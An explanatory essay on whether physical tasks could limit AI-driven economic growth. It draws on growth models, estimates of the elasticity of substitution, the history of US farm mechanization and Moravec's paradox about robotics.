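# Could physical work slow AI-driven economic growth? The evidence from farm mechanization

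## What is the question, and why look to farms for an answer?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's output, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, but apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. Charles Jones (2026) makes this point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that artificial intelligence will speed up growth.

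Whether AI speeds up economic growth may depend on the kind of work it leaves undone. A cognitive task is work that a person could do remotely with a computer, such as drafting a contract or writing software. A physical task requires moving, sensing or handling things on site, such as wiring a house or picking strawberries. If AI soon does most cognitive tasks, the economy might take off, meaning that its growth rate would rise rapidly and stay high. But physical work might instead become a bottleneck, an essential task or input whose slow progress limits total output however fast the rest improves.

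No economy has yet had AI do most of its thinking, so the evidence has to come from models and history. The best-recorded case of machines taking over physical work is the mechanization of farming, especially in the United States.

### Forecasts from 2 percent to 30

Official forecasters do not expect a takeoff soon. On September 16, 2026, the US Federal Reserve published a median projection of 2.4 percent growth for 2027, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026). Early estimates of AI's effect were also fairly small. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a March 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year, and a May 2023 estimate of 2.8 points by three academic economists.

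In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call annual economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say this is not a forecast. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely because too many economic conditions would have to hold at once. People inside the AI industry often expect much more. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects 10 to 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who expects the economy to double and then double again in the 2030s.

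Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, belongs to this second group. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that growth could reach 30 percent a year "and beyond". He expects AI systems to automate AI research first and then solve robotics, so physical work would delay this growth by a few years at most.

These percentages are easier to grasp as levels of output, or how much the economy produces. At 2 percent a year, output is 35 percent higher after 15 years. At 4.7 percent, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, it doubles, and at 30 percent it becomes 51 times as large. An income of $80,000 that kept pace would reach $160,000 at 4.7 percent and about $4.1 million at 30 percent. Moll and Imas recommend deciding first how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. They suspect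 that most people would arrive at lower rates this way. This method helps people check what a forecast means, but it is weak evidence against a high one, because intuition about levels comes from the same 150 years of slow growth. Moll and Imas also say that nothing in standard growth theory holds growth to single digits.

The difference between levels and rates also matters for reading the low estimates. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that such a change would take a few decades. Spread over 20 years, the 19 percent gain adds less than one percentage point to annual growth, and the extra growth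 stops when the change is complete.

A takeoff can fall short of explosive growth, which means growth roughly ten times faster than today's, or growth whose rate keeps rising. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines it more precisely as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier level. Aschenbrenner's 30 percent is right at that threshold. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent is well below it, but would still be a takeoff if it lasted.

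Some of the people involved have bet on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, agreed in August of that year. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that, in some quarter by the end of 2033, US output per person will be at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more before. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it will not. The bet is fair if the chance is 20 percent, so the first group presumably thinks the chance is higher and the second thinks it is lower.

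### Tasks, inputs and shares of income

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse, who charts patients' vital signs, orders supplies, drafts discharge instructions and bathes patients. AI may take over the charting and ordering and help with the drafting, but it cannot bathe patients. The nurse's job changes without disappearing, so the useful question is which tasks machines take over and how much the remaining ones matter.

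The answer depends on whether tasks are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. A mowing machine and a man with a scythe are substitutes for cutting hay. Cutting the hay and getting it into the barn, however, are complements, because a farmer who cuts twice as much gains nothing if the extra hay rots in the field. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below one, every input is essential. Growth models that treat tasks as complements are known as weak-link models, because the scarcest tasks limit output.

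An elasticity below one also means that things that become very cheap tend to shrink as a share of the economy. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of one task falls by half relative to everything else, the economy uses only about 41 percent more of that task relative to the rest, and so spends a smaller share of its income on it. The economist Diane Coyle gives two British examples in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026): electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although modern life depends on both.

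Economists use two further measures to study how machines affected growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. If a farm harvests a tenth more wheat with the same workers, land and machines, its TFP has risen by a tenth. If it harvests more only because the owner bought a second tractor, output per worker has risen but TFP may not have. The second measure is how income is divided. The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land. In the United States, the labor share is now about 60 percent and the capital share about 40 percent. When machines take over tasks, income tends to shift toward capital. This matters for growth because an economy can use its own output to build more machines, which it can't do with workers.

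Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) combine all of these ideas in one model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for Anthropic's research institute. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, but note that some published estimates are below one and others above it. In the model, AI spreads across cognitive tasks at three different speeds.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
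|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP growth over the year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

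Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment. For comparison, growth was 4.7 percent in the fastest year of the 1990s internet boom. The growth figures are logarithmic changes, which slightly understate large increases. A figure of 15.4 percent means that output rises by about 16.6 percent in a year, and it would multiply tenfold in 15 years if that pace continued.

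It is far from clear that this growth would continue. The growth figures cover a single year, during which AI is still spreading through cognitive work, and that spread must end when the cognitive tasks run out. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. So the extreme scenario shows that growth could be very fast for a time without help from robots, but it cannot show that such growth would last. In the last row of the table, the people who do the remaining work become scarce and their pay rises by a third. Higher pay gives employers a reason to look for machines, but forecasters disagree about whether the machines would come within a few years or several decades. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks.

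### What farming can and cannot tell us

In the late 1800s about half of all American workers farmed. Census figures in the US Department of Agriculture's *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent* put the farm share of the labor force at 72 percent in 1820, 53 percent in 1870, 49 percent in 1880 and 37.5 percent in 1900. It was 17 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1959. By 2000 it had fallen to 1.9 percent (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*).

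Counts vary with the source and the definition of a farm worker, but the direction and rough size of the fall are not in doubt. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, find 41 percent for 1880, well below the census series.

A falling share of workers in farming does not necessarily mean that machines were replacing people, though. The number of farm workers grew from 2.1 million in 1820 to 11.6 million in 1910, but the share fell because the rest of the economy grew faster. The number declined only after 1910, reaching 4.1 million in 1959. Using the share alone to date the replacement of farm labor would therefore put its start too early.

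The work was also physical. It took place outdoors, on uneven ground, with plants and animals that differ from one to the next, and the tasks had little in common with each other. *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, an essay on the history of farm work, distinguishes between the need for power and the need for precision. Power was the main obstacle in growing grain, because people and horses tire, while precision is the main obstacle in picking delicate fruit, and fruit harvesting still takes a great deal of hand labor. Farming thus includes tasks that machines took over long ago and tasks that they have barely touched, so we can ask what separated them.

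Farm records also cover machines, wages and output for more than a century. *Historical Statistics of the United States*, a standard reference work, reports that in 1850 an acre of corn took 30 to 35 hours of labor with a walking plow and hand planting. Dimitri and colleagues give counts of work animals from 1900 and of tractors from 1930. Economists already use this history to judge AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, place AI that writes software at the end of a sequence that begins with hoes and continues through horse-drawn plows, tractors and satellite guidance.

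The farm record also shows that an impressive total can come from modest annual growth. According to Historical Statistics of the United States, the typical farm worker in 2000 produced more than fifteen times as much as one in 1900. A fifteenfold rise over a hundred years is about 2.7 percent a year.

Farming may be a misleading guide in several ways, most of which would make it too pessimistic. Each farm machine was built for a few jobs, whereas a capable robot might learn many. People can eat only so much, so cheaper food released workers and income for other uses, and farming shrank from 7.7 percent of GDP in 1930 to 0.7 percent in 2002. Demand for everything that robots could make may have no such limit. Aschenbrenner's forecast also relies on AI helping to design its successors, which farm machines did not do.

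## How do growth models get a takeoff, and how can one unautomated task prevent it?

Growth models can produce a takeoff by two routes. On the production route, machines replace workers, and the economy uses its output to build more machines. On the research route, AI does the research that improves AI and other technology. In a model, either route can lead to very fast growth if machines can do every essential task. Economists disagree much more about what happens when machines can do nearly all of these tasks.

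### Machines built with the output of machines

An economy can't grow for long just by adding machines. A farm with ten workers gains a lot from its first few tractors, but no one is left to drive an eleventh. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. Eventually, yearly investment only replaces the machines that wear out. From then on, output per person rises only if technology improves.

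Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models that they revised in September 2025, show what changes when machines can do everything that workers do. Total output, Y, is then a simple sum:

Y = A × K + B × L

K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the output that one unit of each produces in a year. The eleventh tractor now drives itself, so it adds as much as the first. Diminishing returns to capital have disappeared, and the stock of machines can keep growing at a constant rate:

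growth of K = (share of output invested × A) − share of machines that wear out

Removing diminishing returns does not guarantee a takeoff, though. Suppose, as Jones and Tonetti do in their model, that the economy invests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. The economy now produces about 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. At that ratio, an economy run entirely by machines would grow by only 3 percent a year. To grow by 15 percent, it would have to invest half of its output or use machines that produce output worth their full cost within a year. So the production route depends on machines being cheap and productive as well as capable.

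If technology also keeps raising A, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. The share of income going to workers then falls toward zero, and the rest goes to the owners of machines.

Land and raw materials could limit growth, because machines cannot make more of them. Trammell and Korinek respond that less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources and that this share is not noticeably rising. People also use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek also work out a case in which a fixed 5 percent of income goes to resources and the other 95 percent goes to machines. Growth then stops accelerating and settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Today the divisor is about 0.67, so an economy that now grows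 by 2 percent a year would grow by about 27 percent.

This answer assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between resources and everything else. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that with a lower elasticity, the fixed resource would eventually stop growth, but they think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

A more pressing difficulty is that an economy of machines needs someone or something to dig the ore, pour the concrete and repair the equipment. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machines replace workers only in making other machines. The stock of machines then grows quickly, but if people remain essential for producing what consumers buy, consumption can grow only as fast as those people become more productive.

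### Research that speeds up research

The research route has to overcome a different kind of diminishing returns, because new ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each time the stock of knowledge doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. An economy that relies on human researchers can meet that need only slowly. But if AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the supply of researchers.

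This can produce an explosion. Suppose, for example, that AI does all the research on AI software, and that doubling the software's quality doubles the amount of research done.

- If the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, it also takes the same time, and progress is steady.
- If it takes three times as much, each doubling is slower than the one before.
- If it takes only one and a half times as much, each doubling needs three quarters of the time of the last. When one doubling takes twelve months, the next takes nine and the one after that less than seven. At that pace, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

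In growth theory, a singularity is a date at which a model's output becomes infinite. Actual output cannot become infinite, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before that date, but growth could become very fast before then.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy with several fields of research. Its model has a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field helps the others, as better software might help chip designers, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation that follows trends in AI progress, automating software research completely and other sectors by only 5 percent leads to a singularity within six years.

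That result is startling given how little automation it assumes outside software. Davidson and colleagues also find that it holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. But people dispute whether physical work will be automated that fast, and the simulation cannot settle that question.

There are other reasons for caution about a takeoff driven by automated research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. A million AI researchers help only if someone can divide the work into a million useful pieces and put the results back together. The essay still concludes that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but finds the usual evidence for one weaker than it looks. The economist Benjamin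 Jones (2025) adds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. For example, an AI system that designs drugs in an hour won't speed up drug development much if every trial still takes five years.

Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not cause it alone. If they are right, physical work matters a great deal, because most production involves some.

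### Why the slowest task can set the limit

Automation is at least 200 years old, so it is puzzling that growth has not already accelerated. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, begins with a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In that model the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, and the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by labor's share of income. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year and labor receives two thirds of income, the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Growth rises to 2.7 percent if automation cuts labor's share to a half, and to 13 percent if it cuts the share to a tenth.

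So growth and the capital share should both have risen as machines spread, but for most of the twentieth century they were roughly constant. To explain this, Aghion and colleagues use the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that fast-improving industries tend to shrink as a share of the economy, so slower ones make up more and more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues show that, under some conditions, growth can stay steady and the capital share well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly everything. Similar conditions can prevent an explosion in growth when AI automates research.

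Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a full weak-link model. They write the elasticity of substitution between tasks as σ, the Greek letter sigma, and set it below one. Leaving out a term for general productivity, their production function is equivalent to:

Y^(−p) = a₁ × Y₁^(−p) + a₂ × Y₂^(−p) + … , with p = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is total output. Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that the economy performs, and a₁, a₂ and so on are weights for their importance. Because p is positive, each term on the right gets smaller as the economy performs more of the corresponding task. If the amount of one task were infinite, its term would be zero, but the other terms would remain, so total output would still be finite.

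Jones uses a two-task version with an elasticity of one half in his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Suppose two units of an easy task and two units of a hard one yield one unit of output. Performing ten times as much of the easy task raises output to 1.82, and performing an infinite amount raises it only to 2. The first tenfold improvement provides most of the possible gain, so it matters surprisingly little whether AI is ten times as productive at the easy task or infinitely productive.

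Machines and people are rivals within each task. Jones and Tonetti assume that either can do it, at different speeds, and that firms choose whichever is cheaper. A task passes to capital when:

cost of a machine per hour ÷ its output per hour ≤ wage per hour ÷ a worker's output per hour

Suppose a machine costs $60 an hour and does the work of three people. Firms will use it once the wage passes $20 an hour, the break-even wage above which the machine is cheaper than the workers it replaces. The break-even wage falls when machines become cheaper or faster. People may therefore keep doing a task because wages are low, even though a machine for it exists. They may also keep doing it because machines are bad at it, as they often are at seeing and grasping.

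Under this rule, the firm gains nothing by switching at a wage of exactly $20, because the machine and the three workers cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the workers mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. They calculate that if no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would have been lost. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

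### How much would unlimited thinking be worth?

The same production function gives an upper limit on what AI could add by doing a fixed set of tasks. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that these tasks account for today. In competitive markets, their terms also make up a fraction s of the right-hand side of the production function. If AI does the tasks infinitely well, those terms vanish and a fraction 1 − s is left. Solving for output gives:

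new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. The table also shows the result for software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and for an economy in which only 5 percent of costs still go to people. The last column spreads the gain from cognitive work over ten years.

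| Elasticity σ | Software (2% of costs) | All cognitive work (one third) | 95% of costs | Added growth per year from cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 2.1 times | 1.0 point |
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times | 4.1 points |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times | 12.9 points |

With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite amounts of every kind of thinking would make the economy only about 20 percent larger. Spread over ten years, this one-off gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth. Free and unlimited software alone would give GDP a one-time increase of about 1 percent.

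The rest of the table makes a takeoff harder to rule out. At an elasticity of 0.75, cognitive work alone would add almost 13 percentage points a year to growth for a decade. Even where output has a limit, that limit may be very high. If the tasks left to people made up 5 percent of costs and the elasticity were 0.5, output could grow twentyfold, which is enough for 31 years of growth at 10 percent. One unautomated task can therefore prevent output from becoming infinite, but it may allow decades of very fast growth first.

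The formula also holds the amount of all other work constant, so it assumes that the people whom AI replaces in cognitive jobs do nothing else. Suppose instead that all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. If cognitive and other workers earn the same, the move would double the labor available for those jobs. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then be 1.48 times as large instead of 1.19 times, and at 0.5 it would double. This assumption is too generous, because workers need time to learn new jobs. The gain from automating cognitive work probably lies between the estimates with and without this move, before counting any extra investment or research that the higher output would fund.

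Jones's own figure of 19 percent, which assumes that cognitive labor makes up half of the economy's inputs, corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. He also says in his journal article that growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually removed almost all of the weak links. He says the future probably lies between that and business as usual.

Jones has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, 2026. The article was already in proofs when Anthropic approached him. His estimates are well below those of Anthropic's chief executive, and he published the first versions before he joined, so there is little reason to think the job shaped them. He also co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

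### Simulating the next fifty years

A one-off gain is a poor guide to long-run growth if machines keep taking over tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate an economy in which automation continues and both routes to a takeoff are possible. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3 and assume that people get only 0.5 percent better at any given task each year.

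Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes. If a small share of tasks always needs people, growth first rises and then falls back toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which those people improve. The capital share then ends up at zero, because machines are so plentiful that they earn almost nothing and all income goes to the people doing the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti also study an intermediate case, in which there are always some tasks that need people, but their share keeps shrinking toward zero.

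How soon any of this happens depends on how fast machines improve. In one set of simulations, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Whether machines will eventually do all tasks makes almost no difference for about 75 years.

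In the other set, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, when those machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The results are safer to read as intervals than as dates, because the computer simulation begins around 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate. If machines everywhere began to improve like computers, growth would take about twenty years to reach 10 percent and about forty to explode. Even under that assumption, a typical forecast from inside the AI industry would be too fast.

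Jones and Tonetti also derive a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode:

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ current growth rate

The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above one, growth feeds on itself strongly enough to explode. For US business, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and total growth, including population growth, is 3 percent, so Φ is just under one. For the computer industry, Φ is about two. In the business case, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but it would approach that rate extremely slowly.

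Business as usual is so close to the threshold that small changes in the inputs matter. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if past trends continued. If instead the automation rate were half as high, Φ would be below 0.6 and long-run growth would be a little over 1 percent.

The automation rate is also the least reliable number in the model. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. It estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they warned that this method was the "weak link" in their results. In the March version, halving the automation rate lowers their minimum estimate of the machines' lead over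 people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The results have also changed between versions. In the main simulation, output in 2060 was 19 percent above the constant-growth path in the January version and 13 percent above it in the March version. The growth rate reached in the faster simulation was revised up instead, from just under 10 percent in the March paper to 13 percent in slides that Jones presented in May 2026. The general picture is still a slow acceleration if past trends continue and a much faster one if they don't, but the revisions are a reason not to put much weight on any single date.

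### How well do economists know the elasticity?

The elasticity between tasks matters more than almost anything else in these models, but the evidence for it is indirect because economists have mostly estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues' review of many such studies, which points to an average elasticity of 0.3. More recent work by Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7, though some other estimates are above one.

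Jones and Tonetti argue that these numbers are upper limits on σ. When wages rise, firms can use a little less of the tasks that people do, or they can hand some of those tasks to machines. An estimate of substitution between capital and labor includes both responses, while σ measures only the first. The argument is sound, but it leaves a wide range of possible limits. If the right upper limit is 0.3, unlimited thinking adds at most a fifth to output, while if it is 0.7, the same formula allows output to rise to about 2.6 times its original level.

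They also cite computers as evidence that the elasticity is below one. If it were one or more, an infinite supply of any single task would make output infinite. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet economists are not 100 million times more productive. They can invert a matrix instantly, but they still have to decide which matrix to invert. The share of US business income that goes to owners of computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent even though computers are now everywhere, which is what an elasticity below one predicts.

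However, computers' share of income fell far less than an elasticity of 0.3 would imply if computers did a fixed set of tasks. Suppose computing power per unit of output has risen only a hundredfold since 2000, which is surely too low. The share should then have fallen by a factor of more than 40,000, but it fell by less than a third. Without new tasks, matching that fall would take an elasticity of about 0.93. Jones and Tonetti can account for the difference because in their model computers also take over new tasks, which pushes the share back up. The computer record thus supports an elasticity below one, but it also suggests that new uses can offset most of its effect on the share over a few decades.

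The strongest reason to doubt a fixed limit on growth is that people can substitute more when they have time to find new ways to produce. A bakery with one oven can't replace its baker with a machine this week, but over twenty years it can buy different equipment, change its recipes or move to another building. Jones and Tonetti include part of this in their model. Their list of tasks is fixed, but inventors can find new procedures for each task, as they did for tilling the soil. In their model, the economy can't drop a task or change a product so that the task is no longer needed.

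Trammell and Korinek show how rising wages could make substitution easy even if robots never got cheaper. In their example, the economy can build ordinary equipment, which helps workers, or robots, which replace them. As equipment accumulates, workers become more productive and their wages rise, until a robot is the better investment. If a third of income goes to owners of equipment and a robot that can do everything a worker does costs $1 million, investment switches to robots when there is $500,000 of equipment per worker. From then on, robots and people are perfect substitutes for any additional work, and growth takes off along the production route.

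The example works only if someone can build such a robot at some price. If no machine can do a task, a higher wage just makes the bottleneck more expensive. So the elasticity is a separate question from which tasks machines can do, and the second question may matter more.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, takes this view, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering for growth once the weakest links no longer depend on human labor. Growth would then be limited by things like energy. The author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. He or she thinks the timing of such robots explains nearly all of the disagreement with Jones.

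That identifies where the two sides' predictions differ, though it may be a little too simple, since even capable robots would have to be cheap and numerous before they could remove a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires.

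## Why is physical work harder to automate than thought?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is that machines tend to be bad at things people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, and good at things people find hard. It is the usual reason for expecting AI to take over cognitive tasks long before physical ones.

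Moravec attributes the difference to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors survived by finding food and escaping danger, so natural selection refined their senses and movements. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Walking feels easier than long division because people are much better at it. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, notes that people process only about one digit a second when doing arithmetic, despite using tens of billions of neurons. He estimates that a brain rewired for arithmetic would outperform the early computers a millionfold.

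Moravec also estimated how much computing power a robot would need. The retina checks about a million parts of an image for edges and motion ten times a second, and a computer needs a few hundred instructions for each check. From this he extrapolated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second, though he acknowledged that the extrapolation was risky. That was about a million times what a personal computer could do in 1999, and he expected the gap to close in two or three decades.

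Computer chips kept to that schedule. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip used in AI data centers. But Moravec also thought that broadly competent robots might arrive by 2010, with far less computing power than a human brain. In August 2025, Goldberg (2025) wrote in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that general-purpose robots did not yet exist, so a lack of computing power was apparently not the only obstacle.

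Erdil thinks a skill's age only partly explains why it is hard to automate. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In his account, evolution makes skills hard to copy when they are old and also mattered a great deal for survival. He adds that genes cannot store the skills themselves, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain hold something like 100 terabytes. So evolution must have refined the body and how the brain learns, and a robot needs a substitute for both.

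This suggests a way to guess which tasks machines will take over first. Erdil expects earlier automation where the best people far outperform the typical person, because a wide spread suggests that evolution did little to refine the skill. For example, one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while almost everyone can cross a cluttered room. In December 2024 he predicted that software engineering and the abstract parts of research would be automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery. AI has since advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in plumbing, as he expected, but he calls the theory speculative, and two years is a short time to test it.

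### Data, mistakes and surroundings

Evolution may explain why people are good at physical work, but engineers also face more ordinary problems, including a lack of data to train robots. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, but there is no comparable record of how a hand moves when it folds a towel. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest comparable set of robot data covers about one year.

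To learn a task, robots need video matched with the commands sent to their motors. People can produce this data by operating a robot remotely, but that is slow. Simulation works well for training robots to walk or fly, but badly for training them to handle objects. Friction and contact are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

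Goldberg therefore recommends using robots for narrow jobs in which they can collect data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this, so he has a stake in the approach. The company's package-sorting machines gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years, although all of it comes from similar work.

Robot models are also trained with relatively little computation, which suggests a shortage of data. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robot models for handling objects were trained with about 1 percent as much computation as the largest AI models in other fields. Many of the best robot models come from laboratories that also train those larger models, so these laboratories could presumably have used more computation if it had helped. Epoch AI concludes that scarce data, and perhaps hardware, are holding robots back.

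Mistakes are also more serious in physical work. A language model can write ten drafts and throw nine away, but a robot can't undo a fall down the stairs. Moravec describes how customers in the 1990s rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck or rolled over someone's foot, but accepted robots that went six months between failures. If a robot acts once every ten seconds, eight hours a day, it acts about 60,000 times a month. At that rate, customers rejected one failure in 60,000 actions and accepted one in 360,000. The acceptable failure rate depends on the job, however. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and the business still works because a person can deal with it.

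Robots are also slow to learn from mistakes. A computer can test thousands of versions of a program in the time a robot takes to fold one towel. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) lists the difficulty of getting such feedback among the things that make a task hard to automate.

Changing surroundings also make physical work hard to automate. The most common mobile robots of the 1990s followed wires under factory floors. Installing the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the robots made sense only in large factories that rarely changed. Newer robots could follow markers such as bar codes, but a blocked corridor or a shifted bar code disrupted their navigation, and changing a route required an expert. Moravec says many customers wanted these robots until they learned of these limitations.

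It is less clear how much the robot's body matters. Moravec thought engineers could already build bodies good enough for manual work and lacked only the software to control them. If he was right, better software could make robots useful quickly. But factories would still have to build each robot, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls the paradox "neither true nor useful" in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He says nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers pay little attention to either group. They study tasks that only people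 do well, because those make good challenges, and tasks that only machines do well, because those make useful products. If you look only at these tasks, the ones that are easy for people will seem to be hard for machines, and vice versa.

Narayanan suspects that the important difference is between closed and open problems. Chess has complete rules and a clear winner, so a computer can practice millions of games and learn from each result. Legal argument has no comparable way to score each attempt. A computer can check a formal proof, so recent progress in mathematics fits his explanation as well as it fits Moravec's.

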